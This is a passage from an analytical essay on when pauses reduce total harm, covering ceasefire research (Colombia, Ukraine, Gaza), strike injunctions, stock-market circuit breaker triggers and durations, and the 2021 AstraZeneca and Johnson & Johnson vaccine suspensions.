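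*Bayesian hidden Markov models for latent variable labeling assignments in conflict research* (Williams, Hermansen and colleagues, 2021) combined this list with weekly counts of battle deaths in 170 countries. It included only ceasefires that covered a whole conflict and were meant to suspend it, leaving out local truces, final settlements and renewals. Because records of when ceasefires actually ended are unreliable, it treated the first five weeks of each as the ceasefire period.

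Their model sorts every week in each country into one of three conditions: no violence, stable violence (about four deaths a week) or intense violence (about 240). It then estimates how ceasefires change the chance of moving from one condition to another. For a country with average income, population and level of democracy, their estimates convert into these weekly chances:

| Change in the level of violence | Ordinary week | Two weeks before a ceasefire | During a ceasefire |
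|---|---|---|---|
| From stable to none | 0.9% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| From stable to intense | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| From intense to none | 9% | 3% | 11% |

When violence is stable, a ceasefire raises the chance that it stops within five weeks from about 4% to 14%. This is good evidence that ceasefires have an effect, but most ceasefires of this kind don't stop the violence completely in that time.

The middle column shows the closest wartime parallel to the rush before a trading halt. In the two weeks before a ceasefire, stable violence is about five times as likely as usual to become intense, and intense violence is much less likely to end. Williams and colleagues call this a major finding and suggest that armies fight harder to improve their positions before the lines freeze. Because intense weeks kill so many people, even a 1.1 percentage point increase in the risk of violence becoming intense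 would add nearly three expected deaths to each of those two weeks.

The causation could also run the other way, as they acknowledge, because heavy fighting pushes people to negotiate. Clayton, Nygård and colleagues (2022) argue in *Costs and Cover* that the parties are more willing to accept a ceasefire when violence is intense. In South Sudan, some of the bloodiest weeks in a year came just before the agreement of June 2018. If the killing brought about the ceasefire, it is not an anticipation cost. Telling the two apart would require a case where fighting rose after both sides had agreed on a start date, and weekly national figures are too coarse to show this.

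In a simpler comparison, Williams and colleagues found about 2.4 fewer deaths a week after ceasefires than before them, with a margin of error from 1.1 to 3.8. They excluded the two weeks before each ceasefire and the five weeks of the ceasefire, then compared the four weeks on either side. Excluding the two weeks before avoids comparing the aftermath with an unusual peak, but it also leaves out any deaths from a last-minute rush. With some other choices of weeks, the reduction is no longer significant.

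Averages also hide large differences between wars. In Sudan, a ceasefire in early 2003 began a fairly quiet period that lasted until the government and the southern rebels signed a full peace agreement in 2005. Syria has had more than 130 ceasefires, many of which had no effect or preceded an escalation.

### Pressure and mediation from outside

Luttwak objected mainly to ceasefires that outsiders impose. The bargaining theory predicts fairly clearly that when a powerful state pressures two armies into stopping, one of them will be tempted to start again once the pressure eases, because the terms may not match what either expects to gain by fighting. Research on wars between states supports this. Ceasefires that third parties pressed on the two sides were significantly more likely to fail, and ceasefires lasted longer when one side had consistently won the battles.

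How long a ceasefire lasts seems to depend heavily on the kind of outside pressure behind it. Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, studied ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001. Those that came with diplomatic pressure broke down sooner, economic pressure made no difference in the long run, and military pressure was associated with a longer peace. The results held when she compared only the most similar ceasefires with and without pressure. She thinks pressure that commits outsiders to little fails because, unlike a willingness to use force, it doesn't change what the two sides expect to gain from another war.

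Mediation, in which an outsider helps two sides agree but cannot bind them, has a similar problem. In *Agreement without peace*, Beardsley (2008) studied international crises from 1918 to 2001 and argued that mediation helps at first but leaves less durable agreements. The parties may sign because a mediator offers aid or threatens sanctions, then lose their reasons for keeping the agreement as the mediator loses interest and their own demands change. An older study, *Mediating International Crises*, found that mediated crises ended in agreement more often and tended towards lower tension in the long term.

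Constantin Ruhe and Iris Volg reanalyzed the evidence in *Sticks and carrots for peace* and reached a different conclusion from Beardsley's. Crises in which mediators used threats and rewards were substantially more stable afterwards than crises without mediation. The advantage faded and was no longer significant after several years, but it did not turn into a disadvantage. Gentler mediation appeared to make no difference.

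Much of the dispute is about which measure to use. In a hypothetical comparison of 100 crises with a mediator and 100 without, five of the mediated crises and 30 of the others flare up again in the first year. In the second year, 20% of the remaining mediated crises flare up (19 of 95), but only 10% of the others (7 of 70). After two years, 76 of the mediated crises are still quiet, against 63 of the others, even though the second-year rate alone makes mediation look harmful. The mediated crises' second-year rate may be higher simply because the most fragile unmediated crises had already flared up again.

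In his reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley accepts that counting how many crises stay quiet makes the trade-off clearer, and that gentle mediation does less good than he first estimated. He maintains that the changing rate still matters for testing why peace fails. For total harm, Ruhe and Volg's measure is better, because a mediator who delays a war by five years has at least spared people five years of fighting. Beardsley's work does show that a mediator who plans to leave should expect trouble later and should not judge the agreement by its first few months.

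### Why hard cases mislead

Mediators and peacekeepers don't choose wars at random. Suppose that 100 easy conflicts have a 10% chance of relapse and 100 hard ones have a 50% chance. Mediators take on 80 of the hard conflicts and 20 of the easy ones, and have no effect. In the group with mediators, 42 conflicts relapse, and in the group without them, only 18 do. Someone who simply compared the two groups would conclude that mediation more than doubles the risk. Even if the mediators had prevented a fifth of the relapses in their group, it would still have far more than the other group.

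Pechenkina's matching accounts only for measured features of a war, so it solves only part of this problem. Rohner, reviewing the research, concludes that it has proven difficult to establish whether mediation causes peace. He is more positive about military peacekeeping, which he says can play a key role if combined with security guarantees, power-sharing and trust-building measures.

Virginia Page Fortna's research on civil wars is the best-known evidence for this. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), she found that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is most fragile, and that they cut the risk of another war by more than half once she accounted for this. Her earlier work on wars between states found that ceasefires lasted longer when the agreement included practical arrangements such as demilitarized zones and monitors. Williams and colleagues think this earlier research has serious methodological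 limits, but the mechanism is plausible. A buffer zone makes a surprise attack harder, and a monitor can tell each side whether the other is moving artillery, so both reduce the harm opponents can do by using a pause to prepare, without shortening the pause.

### Colombia

Colombia allows a closer comparison than most countries because one rebel group stopped fighting while another carried on. *Peace Dividends* (2023) compares towns where the FARC, then the country's largest rebel group, had been active with towns where a rival group, the ELN, had been. In data from 2009 to 2019, most measures of violence fell significantly more in the FARC's towns after its ceasefire began, and the improvement lasted through 2019.

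This is strong evidence that a ceasefire can bring lasting calm, though it has two weaknesses. The FARC's ceasefire led to a peace agreement and disarmament, so the results for later years reflect those as well as the ceasefire itself. And if fighters or criminal businesses moved from the FARC's towns into the ELN's, violence would have risen in the comparison group, exaggerating the ceasefire's benefit.

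Gustavo Petro, who became president in August 2022, then tried to negotiate ceasefires with all the remaining armed groups, a policy he called "Total Peace". ACLED, which monitors armed conflicts, wrote in the title of its assessment that the policy reduced violence "but armed groups grew stronger", which is almost exactly the harm expected when a pause gives opponents time to prepare. (*DataSTORM* (2026), a paper on automated research, uses the assessment as a test case.) Whether the policy reduces total harm will depend on what those groups do with their added strength.

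In *Muddying the Waters*, Braithwaite and Butcher (2023) found that ceasefires in African civil wars between 1990 and 2015 broke down faster when more organizations opposed the government and when those organizations were more ideologically divided. A government that stops fighting one group may look weak to other armed groups, and a group that has not signed the truce can still wreck it.

### Ukraine and Gaza

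In the war in Ukraine, each side has been wary of a ceasefire that could give the other time to rebuild its forces. In October 2022, after Ukrainian troops had retaken much of the Kharkiv region, Kyiv refused a Russian call for talks and a ceasefire. It feared that Russia wanted time to conscript soldiers and resupply, and Russian sources later confirmed that this had been the plan, according to Min. In March 2025, when Russia had the upper hand, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Vladimir Putin did not agree to it, and asked publicly whether Ukraine would use the 30 days to mobilize troops, train them and take delivery of weapons.

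Each refusal came from the side that was gaining ground, as the bargaining theory predicts, since that side has more to lose if its opponent recovers. But a leader who just wants to keep fighting can also use fear of rearmament as an excuse. A proposal for monitored limits on both sides' arms deliveries and troop movements would help show whether the fear is real.

Israel and Hamas completed the first stage of a ceasefire in Gaza in early 2025. Mediators announced the deal on January 15, to begin on January 19. In the days between, Israeli strikes killed more than 100 people, according to Gaza's civil defense agency. These deaths show how many people can be killed between an agreement and its start, but they don't prove that there was a rush to strike before the ceasefire began, because strikes had also killed dozens of people on many days earlier that month.

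The first stage lasted 42 days. Hamas returned 33 Israeli hostages, eight of them dead, Israel freed well over a thousand Palestinian prisoners, and far more aid trucks entered Gaza than in the preceding months. Preparation for more fighting also continued. In February, Israel received a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs that the previous American administration had held back, and Israeli officials accused Hamas of using the truce to regroup. Israel stopped aid from entering on March 2 and resumed large-scale bombing on March 18. Gaza's health ministry, whose counts don't separate fighters from civilians, reported more than 400 deaths that day.

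Nobody can say whether the truce raised the war's total death toll. If the war had otherwise continued at 30 deaths a day, a deliberately cautious guess, about 1,700 people would have died in the 58 days from January 19 to March 18, far more than died on the first day of renewed bombing. But the war then went on until another ceasefire in October 2025. The truce may have merely postponed some of that later fighting, and the war might have ended sooner without it. The release of hostages and the aid that fed people are easier to credit to the truce, and they were real benefits even if it did nothing to shorten the war.

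### Strikes

A strike is also a costly contest that shows each side how much the other can bear, and governments sometimes order a pause in it. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a US president who believes a strike or lockout would endanger national health or safety can appoint a board of inquiry and then have the government ask a federal court to order work to continue for up to 80 days. Federal mediators help the two sides bargain, and if they haven't settled after 60 days, the board reports the employer's latest offer. Officials then have 15 days to hold a workers' vote on the offer and five more to certify the result. After that, the workers may strike.

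During those 80 days, employers and their customers build up stocks, and the union saves money for strike pay. Stockpiles protect the public from shortages, but they let an employer hold out longer, so a strike after the delay may last longer. The delay can also move a strike from the busy season, when it would have hurt the employer most, to a quiet one. And if both sides expect an injunction, neither has much reason to make its best offer before a court issues one.

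Several famous disputes did end during the 80 days. The steel strike of 1959 had lasted 116 days when an injunction sent the workers back, and the companies settled with the union in January 1960. In October 2002, President George W. Bush obtained an injunction after employers had locked dockworkers out of the West Coast ports for ten days. The employers soon accused the dockworkers of deliberately working slowly, which the union denied, but the two sides reached a deal in late November. In both disputes, each side had already learned from a long or expensive stoppage what the other could withstand. But dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts went back on strike after injunctions ran out in 1962, 1964 and 1968.

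Such cases can't show what would have happened without the delay. Canada offers a better test, because labor laws differ between provinces and have changed over time. *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages* (Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy, 1999) used records of large private-sector contract negotiations in Canada from January 1967 to March 1993. Many of the laws required unions and employers to go through government conciliation before a strike could begin. The study found that these policies had largely failed to reduce the cost of strikes.

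The records were detailed enough to show an effect of other laws. Where provinces banned employers from hiring replacement workers, strikes were more frequent and longer, and wages were higher. This makes it less likely that the study missed a large benefit from compulsory conciliation. The Canadian results are a weaker guide to national emergencies, though. A strike in an ordinary contract dispute mostly harms the company and its workers, while an injunction that keeps ports open for 80 days protects many people outside the dispute, even if the strike still happens afterwards.

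## Setting the trigger and the length

Whoever writes a pause rule has to choose its numbers, such as a 7% fall in a share index or an 80-day delay to a strike. Even a pause with a sound purpose can do net harm if its trigger is too sensitive or it lasts too long.

### When an alarm justifies a stop

A stop is worthwhile only if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *H* is the harm a stop would avert if it is, and *C* is the cost of stopping, which people bear whether the danger was real or not.

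*p* is easy to overestimate because the dangers that justify a stop are usually rare. Suppose danger is present in 1 case in 1,000, and a detector (such as a price rule, a bank's fraud filter or a monitor on an AI agent) catches 95% of the real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 harmless cases. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about 4.5%, so a stop must prevent at least 22 times as much harm when the danger is real as the stop itself causes.

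Catching every real case would lower that ratio only from 22 to 21, while halving the false alarms would lower it to about 11.5. When danger is rare, designers therefore gain far more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few real cases.

A trigger can do net good and still be too sensitive. Suppose a stricter setting of the same detector catches only 70 of the 100 real cases but flags only 200 harmless ones, and each stop causes 1 unit of harm and prevents 50 when the danger is real. The sensitive setting prevents 4,750 units of harm and causes 2,093, for a net gain of 2,657. The strict setting prevents 3,500 and causes 270, for a net gain of 3,230. The strict setting does better because the sensitive one makes 1,823 more stops to catch 25 more real cases. The sensitive setting is better only if stopping a real case prevents more than about 73 times the harm that a stop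 causes.

### A trigger that shrank

American exchanges introduced market-wide halts in October 1988, with triggers fixed in points of the Dow Jones index. A government working group had recommended reviewing the triggers every quarter to keep them near 12% and 20% of the index. The exchanges did not change them until early 1997, and by then the index had roughly tripled.

| Date | First trigger | Second trigger |
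|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 points (12%) | 400 points (19%) |
| July 1996 | 250 points (4.5%) | 400 points (7%) |
| Early 1997, after an increase | 350 points (5.4%) | 550 points (8.5%) |
| October 27, 1997 | 350 points (4.5%) | 550 points (7.1%) |
| April 1998 | 10% | 20% |

The rule first stopped the market on October 27, 1997, for half an hour, during a sell-off over financial turmoil in Asia. A fall of only 4.54% triggered the halt, and the index had fallen at least that much on 11 earlier days since 1945, according to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). SEC staff interviewed traders at the busiest brokerage firms and fund companies. Every firm thought the trigger was too low, and few reported panic or serious trouble in trading. Most had waited for the market to reopen, and the staff called the halt "benign but of little utility".

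After the reopening, shares in the S&P 500 fell 0.10% a minute, compared with 0.03% in the hour and a half before the halt, and the cost of trading them rose. The second trigger required only a one-hour halt, but the Dow reached it at 3:30 p.m. and the exchange closed at 4:00, so trading did not resume until the next morning. One firm lost more than $1 million on an options position it could not close. Traders told the SEC that such losses could have been severe on a day when many options expired.

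Nearly all the firms said the second trigger had pulled the market down. They could not tell whether traders feared the trigger itself or the early close, and the SEC staff pointed out that the fall did not speed up steadily as the trigger approached. So the evidence does not establish that the first halt caused the second fall. The case that the first halt was a false stop is much stronger, because trading had been orderly and hardly anyone found a use for the 30 minutes.

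In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages, with a third trigger at 30%, and began recalculating the point values every quarter. They also stopped applying the 10% trigger after 2:30 p.m., so that a late fall would not prevent a normal close. In *Testimony of Arthur Levitt, Chairman, U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Levitt (1998) told senators that triggers of 10% and 20% would have stopped the market in only two episodes since 1915, the crashes of 1929 and 1987. Regulators later tightened the triggers to the present 7%, 13% and 20%. Hui Chen, whose model of circuit breakers appeared earlier, told MIT Sloan that such rules had been based "largely on intuition and trial and error".

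Setting the trigger as a percentage solves only part of the problem, because a fall that is very rare in a calm decade may be fairly common in a volatile one. By early November 2026, Seoul's 8% trigger had halted trading ten times that year.

A trigger could also measure the danger more directly. Sifat and Mohamad describe Madhavan's proposal to halt continuous trading when the bid-ask spread exceeds a critical level, which would depend on recent spreads and trading volume. A price may fall far just because the news is bad, whereas a very wide spread indicates that few people are willing to trade. Under this rule, the first halt on October 27 probably would not have happened. The rule might not prevent a rush, though, because dealers who expect a halt may widen their spreads and so help trigger it.

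### Why old records mislead

As Chen and colleagues warned, a regulator who relies on price records from before a rule existed will underestimate how often the rule stops the market, and the error can be large.

Suppose that in 20 years without a rule, an index fell by 5% or more on four days, and by between 4% and 5% on another 12. The regulator sets the trigger at 5% and expects a halt every five years on average. But once the rule exists, traders start selling ahead of a possible halt whenever the index is down 4%. If this pushes the fall to 5% on a third of those 12 days, there will be eight halts in 20 years instead of four. The rule will have caused the four extra halts, because without it the market would have turned around before falling 5% on those days.

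This undercount leads regulators to choose triggers that are too tight. It is worse for tight triggers, because many more days come within a percentage point of a 5% fall than of a 10% fall. It is probably smaller for a 15-minute halt than for one that lasts the rest of the day, but even then a regulator would do well to treat the historical count as a minimum.

### Thresholds that change with conditions

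The best threshold may also depend on why people are selling. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) models a market with two trading periods. In either period, a shock may leave investors needing cash at the same time. A dealer buys what they sell but lowers the price with each sale, so the last to sell get the worst prices. Some investors therefore sell in the first period even if no shock has occurred, in case one comes in the second.

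If the shock does come, this early selling changes who gets the good prices but leaves total welfare the same. If it doesn't come, the selling was a waste. The ideal rule would stop investors from selling early out of fear and let them sell when they need cash now, but a regulator who sees only falling prices cannot tell the two apart. The best threshold therefore depends on the probabilities:

- If a shock has probably already occurred, the threshold should be loose, because most sellers have a good reason to trade.
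- If a later shock is fairly likely, the threshold should be tight, because there is a lot of wasteful early selling to prevent.
- If a later shock is possible but unlikely, a threshold that is too tight encourages early selling.

The third result arises because a tight threshold, by stopping trading sooner, limits how much an early seller can lose. Suppose selling now is worth 2 cents a share as insurance against a later shock. Without a halt rule, investors stop joining the rush to sell once they expect the rush to lower the price they get by more than 2 cents. If trading stops after a 1-cent fall, nobody can lose more than 1 cent by trying to sell, so everyone has a reason to try. Bongaerts and colleagues think this fits the failure of China's circuit breaker.

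The paper proposes a forward-looking rule that is strictest when the expected losses from a needless run are greatest, and it shows how to estimate the two probabilities from market data. It also identifies conditions in which a circuit breaker reduces welfare, so exchanges should not use one. The model leaves out traders who know more than others, so it offers little guidance on halts that follow important news.

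Winkelmann and Yao studied those halts. The Chicago exchange that runs the main S&P 500 futures contract pauses trading for five seconds if the price moves too far within a thousandth of a second or within one second. In July 2024 the one-second limit was 4.5 index points. Of 69 US inflation announcements between January 2020 and October 2025, 14 set off a pause, always within two seconds of the release. These pauses interrupted price moves that were justified by new information.

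Winkelmann and Yao compared the price 30 seconds after each announcement with the price they would expect, given how far inflation had differed from forecasts and how much attention the public was paying to inflation. The gap was too large to be chance for seven of the 14 announcements with a pause, and for about 9% of the other 55. In all seven cases the price had moved too far. They suggest that pauses act as extra news and push prices further.

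The causation could easily run the other way, because an overshooting price is more likely to trip the limit. The expected prices were also estimates based on the 55 announcements without a pause, which mostly contained smaller surprises, so they may be poor estimates for large surprises. The gaps generally did not close within ten minutes, which could mean that the expected prices were wrong and the market prices were right.

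Their practical advice doesn't depend on this dispute. They recommend wider limits when important news arrives, and an exchange knows well in advance when inflation figures will be released. They acknowledge that a pause would then be a less reliable warning of a sudden price move. Pauses of 5 to 20 seconds probably do little harm either way.

### How long to pause

Suppose a danger fades by itself at a rate of 1/τ, so that about 37% of it is left after τ days, and each day of waiting costs *c*. If a pause long enough to outlast the danger would avert harm *B*, then a pause of *T* days has a net benefit of

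*B*(1 − exp(−*T*/τ)) − *cT*

Each extra day averts less harm than the day before but costs the same. The best length is the point at which the two are equal:

*T* = τ ln(*B*/(*c*τ))

This holds only if *B* is greater than *c*τ. Otherwise even the first hour of a pause causes more harm than it prevents, and it is better not to pause.

With *B* = 100, τ = 2 days and *c* = 10 a day, the best length is about 3.2 days:

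| Length of pause | Harm averted | Cost of waiting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 39 | 10 | +29 |
| 3.2 days | 80 | 32 | +48 |
| 7 days | 97 | 70 | +27 |
| 14 days | 100 | 140 | −40 |

The 14-day pause prevents almost all the harm it targets but is still worse than no pause. In this example, a pause longer than about 9.9 days does net harm, and a one-day pause does slightly more good than a week-long one.

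A danger that fades more slowly needs a longer pause, but only up to a point. With the same *B* and *c*, the best length is never more than about 3.7 days, however slowly the danger fades. If τ is 10 days or more, the best length is zero, because no day of waiting removes enough danger to outweigh the harm it causes.

The best pause is also shorter when the trigger is unreliable. If only a fraction *p* of alarms are real, the expected benefit is *p* × *B* instead of *B*. If half the alarms are real, the best length in the example drops from 3.2 days to 1.8. If only 4.5% are real, as with the detector above, no pause is worthwhile.

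The formula leaves out harms that don't depend on the pause's length, such as a rush beforehand or confusion at the restart. These don't change the best length, but if they total more than 48, the pause does more harm than good. The formula also applies only if the danger fades, which it may not do during a ceasefire in which one army is bringing up artillery.

Direct evidence about length is rare, because long pauses usually follow worse events than short ones. *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) avoids this problem by studying trading halts in London in the summer of 2011. The exchange added a random period of up to 30 seconds before trading in a halted share resumed, so chance alone decided how long that period lasted. A longer period led to noisier prices afterwards in falling shares but made no clear difference in rising ones. Because the timing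 was random, this is good evidence that the extra seconds did some harm in falling shares. But the effect was short-lived, and it would be risky to apply a result about seconds to pauses of hours or days.

### Fixed and flexible endings

A flexible pause ends when a condition is met, as in Tokyo, where trading resumes once orders match at a permitted price. Such a pause is useful when nobody knows in advance how quickly the danger will fade. On October 27, 1997, most New York shares had no large imbalance between buy and sell orders, so a flexible rule would probably have reopened the market well before the 30-minute halt ended. Magnani and Munro found in laboratory markets that a pause helps mainly when accurate information arrives during it. If that is true elsewhere, it makes sense to end the pause when the information arrives.

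When a pause has a fixed length, people know when they can act again, nobody has to judge whether conditions have improved, and those who benefit from the pause cannot prolong it. A government that can extend a moratorium until it is satisfied that an activity is safe may never lift it, so a flexible pause generally needs a maximum length.

A flexible pause can be only slightly better than a well-chosen fixed one. Suppose that in the example above, τ is equally likely to be half a day or five days. A flexible pause that always ended at the best moment would have an average net benefit of about 48, compared with about 46 for the best fixed length, which is about 1.8 days. A fixed pause does badly mainly when it is far too long.

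### Automatic or discretionary stops

The main argument for automatic triggers comes from October 20, 1987, the day after the stock market crash, when several American options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating. Rumors spread that major firms had failed. The Brady Commission concluded that planned halts were far better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". An automatic rule also works faster than a committee, and one of the American halts in March 2020 came a second after the opening.

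Officials with discretion can use information that isn't part of the trigger. In October 1997, they could have seen that trading was orderly and left the market open. But an official who lets a crash continue is likely to be blamed more than one who halts trading unnecessarily, so discretion may lead to more unnecessary halts.

The effect of discretionary halts is hard to measure. Brugler and Linton describe a 1994 study by Lee and colleagues, which found more volatility and trading after discretionary halts in single shares than at comparable times. But officials had presumably chosen shares with unsettling news, which would have been volatile anyway. A reasonable compromise is to start the pause automatically and let officials end it early, since they have more time to judge whether a halt is still useful than to decide whether to call one.

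### Public or secret thresholds

Exchanges usually publish their thresholds, which lets investors plan for a halt and lets outsiders check that the exchange has applied its rule fairly. European guidelines also require exchanges to announce the start, type, any extension and end of a halt immediately, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on guidelines on the calibration of circuit breakers* (2017).

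A regulator can supervise a threshold without making it public. ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025), from the European Union's securities regulator, proposes new rules that separate the details exchanges must publish from those they must give to national authorities. Exchanges would base thresholds on each product's liquidity, price level and volatility, and change them using statistical evidence where possible, according to The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (2025).

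Traders can rush to beat a trigger even if it is kept secret to prevent this, because they can guess roughly where it is. Suppose they know only that trading will stop somewhere between a 5% and a 9% fall, with every level equally likely. When the index is down 5%, there is a 25% chance that a further one-point fall will stop trading. At 6% the chance is 33%, at 7% it is 50%, and at 8% a halt is certain. Secrecy makes the rush more gradual, but it starts earlier, on days when a public 7% trigger would still have seemed far away. The first halt also reveals roughly where the trigger is, and until then anyone who learns it from a friend at the exchange can profit at other investors' expense.

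In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a trigger based on volatility weakens the rush. Such a trigger may be better than keeping the trigger secret, because the exchange could still publish the rule.

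## Withdrawing a technology that people already rely on

People can keep using what they already have when a regulator delays a new product, but they have to find a replacement, often within days, when it suspends one they already use. The replacement may be scarce or more dangerous than the suspended product, so whether a suspension reduces total harm depends mainly on how safe and available the replacement is.

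Suppose that a product kills *d* of every million people who use it. After a suspension, a share *s* of them switch to a substitute that kills *a* per million, and the rest go without, which kills *g* per million. Then

*change in deaths per million users* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *g* − *d*

If a vaccine kills 2 people per million through a side effect, and going without it during a pandemic kills 100 per million, suspending it saves lives only if more than 98% of people get a perfectly safe substitute at once. When a power source is withdrawn, nearly everyone gets substitute electricity, so the withdrawal saves lives only if the coal and gas that replace it kill fewer people than it did.

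### A week without AstraZeneca's vaccine

By March 10, 2021, doctors had reported 30 cases of blood clots among roughly 5 million Europeans who had received AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022, *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*). The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, said this was no higher than the rate in the general population. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* records that 17 EU countries had nonetheless suspended the vaccine by March 16. On March 18 the EMA announced that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries resumed after a pause of about a week, though Denmark and Norway never did. Regulators later confirmed that the vaccine can cause a rare combination of clots and low blood platelets.

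Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021), in *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2*, estimated how many people would die of Covid-19 because of doses missed during a pause in vaccination. Their model divides a country's population into those who can catch the virus, are incubating it, are infectious or are immune, and tracks daily movement between these groups. They assumed 100,000 doses a day, each 59% effective, ran the model 1,000 times with and without a pause, and counted the extra deaths over 500 days.

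| Length of pause | Extra Covid-19 deaths, Italy | Extra Covid-19 deaths, France | Clotting deaths avoided in each country, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 260 | 130 | 2 |
| 7 days | 790 | 160 | 4 |
| 14 days | 1,700 | 430 | 8 |

The last column applies their rate of six suspected cases per million doses and assumes that every case is fatal. Faranda and colleagues instead compared each pause with the clotting deaths from 500 days of vaccination, up to about 300 in each country. That comparison is wrong for a one-week pause, which prevents only the clots that one week of vaccination would cause. Italy's figures are higher than France's because the virus was spreading faster there.

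The model almost certainly overstates the harm because it includes only one vaccine, whereas AstraZeneca's made up only a small part of Europe's vaccinations. Nobody in the model can get Pfizer's or Moderna's instead, and the campaign stays seven days behind after a seven-day pause. If daily doses double after the pause for as many days as it lasted, the extra deaths fall by about half. Estimates from such models also vary widely. A column quoted in *Scoring my AstraZeneca predictions* estimates that stopping France's entire vaccination campaign for a week would have caused about 1,800 deaths, 11 times the figure above, although that scenario probably involves more missed doses.

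Still, the pauses prevented very few clots. Even if substitutes and catching up eliminated 95% of the deaths the model estimates for Italy, about 40 would remain, while the pause prevented at most four clotting cases. By these numbers, the suspensions probably increased deaths overall unless they had some other benefit.

### Ten days without Johnson & Johnson's

The United States paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on April 13, 2021, after six women developed clots in the veins that drain the brain. Nearly 7 million people had received the vaccine by then. By April 21, officials had confirmed 15 cases of the clotting disorder, three of them fatal, after about 8 million doses. On April 23 an expert committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccinating all adults, with a warning about the clots.

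MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, report the estimates the committee used. Resuming vaccination at half the earlier rate would prevent between 586 and 1,435 Covid-19 deaths over six months and cause about 26 clotting cases. For the full rate, *Population-Level Risk-Benefit Analysis*, by the US public health agency CDC, estimates that vaccination would prevent 882 to 2,226 deaths and cause 45 clotting cases.

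These figures are for six months without the vaccine. A proportional share for ten days is about 50 to 120 deaths, compared with two or three clotting cases. Even that estimate assumes that nobody who missed a dose got one later or got a different vaccine, though most Americans could do either.

The average American had a good substitute for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, but many of the people waiting for it did not. *Experts weigh the potential harms of pausing Johnson & Johnson vaccinations* (Croll, 2021) reports that more than 7,000 vaccination sites were using only that vaccine. It needs one dose and can be stored in an ordinary refrigerator, so local programs had saved it for people who were hard to reach twice. In a CDC survey, 68% of programs said they had focused its use on homeless people and 64% on people who could not leave home.

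South Africa had no substitute for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which it was giving to health workers. It had dropped AstraZeneca's in February because of doubts about how well it worked against the local variant. When the United States paused Johnson & Johnson's, South Africa also paused it for two weeks, just as its third wave of infections was starting (PLOS Blogs, *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*). No one seems to have measured the consequences.

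A narrower pause might have done better. Thirteen of the 15 confirmed cases were in women aged 18 to 49. By the committee's figures, every million doses given to women of that age prevented six Covid-19 deaths in a month and caused seven clotting cases, while every million given to women of 50 and over prevented 394 deaths and caused one case. The committee considered limiting the vaccine to people over 50, but that would have prevented far fewer deaths, partly because it would also have excluded younger men, who faced little risk from clots. MacNeil and colleagues give no estimate for excluding only younger women.

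### Willingness to be vaccinated

Critics feared that both pauses would put people off vaccines altogether, which could do far more harm than a week of missed doses.

People became wary of the suspended vaccines. The share of Americans willing to get the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 49% before the pause to 19% by April 19. In Europe, *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* reports that the AstraZeneca suspension raised hesitancy by four percentage points, mostly for a single week.

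*Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) found a much larger swing in a survey of people in and around Luxembourg. Willingness to be vaccinated was falling sharply before the EMA's statement of March 18 and jumped by almost 50 percentage points right after it. The direction is believable, but the size isn't, because the estimate depends on about 130 people who answered within several days of the statement and its margin of error runs from about 21 to 83 points.

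Vaccination rates are better evidence than stated intentions. Jain and Lorgelly used difference-in-differences to compare 19 European countries that paused AstraZeneca's vaccine with nine that did not. They estimated that the pause lowered the share of adults with a first dose of any vaccine by about half a percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the study covered only 28 countries, and its results imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so it could also have missed a substantial effect. People in the other nine countries heard the same news, so the comparison can't detect a loss of confidence across all of Europe.

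The American evidence conflicts. *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler, 2022), a Stanford undergraduate thesis, models how vaccination would have spread without the pause. It estimates that the pause reduced first doses by 1.2 million a week, or 11 million by mid-June, and may have led to as many as 500 deaths. Surveys suggest otherwise. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) found no significant change in the trend of hesitancy, although people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* also found no effect on intentions, and attributes the slowdown to most enthusiastic people having already had their shots.

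That explanation is a serious problem for Kohler's estimate. If people eager to be vaccinated were running out in mid-April, vaccinations would have slowed that month even without the pause. A model that assumes a later slowdown would wrongly include this decline in the pause's estimated effect.

The surveys are also hard to interpret. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) tracked the share of unvaccinated Americans who were hesitant. It rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 during it, then leveled off. The leveling off may not mean that confidence held, because the share rises whenever a willing person gets vaccinated and would also level off if willing people stopped getting their shots. A large, lasting loss of confidence looks unlikely on the evidence as a whole, but a loss of one or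 two million vaccinations would be hard to see in any of these studies.

### Trust, and what doctors learned

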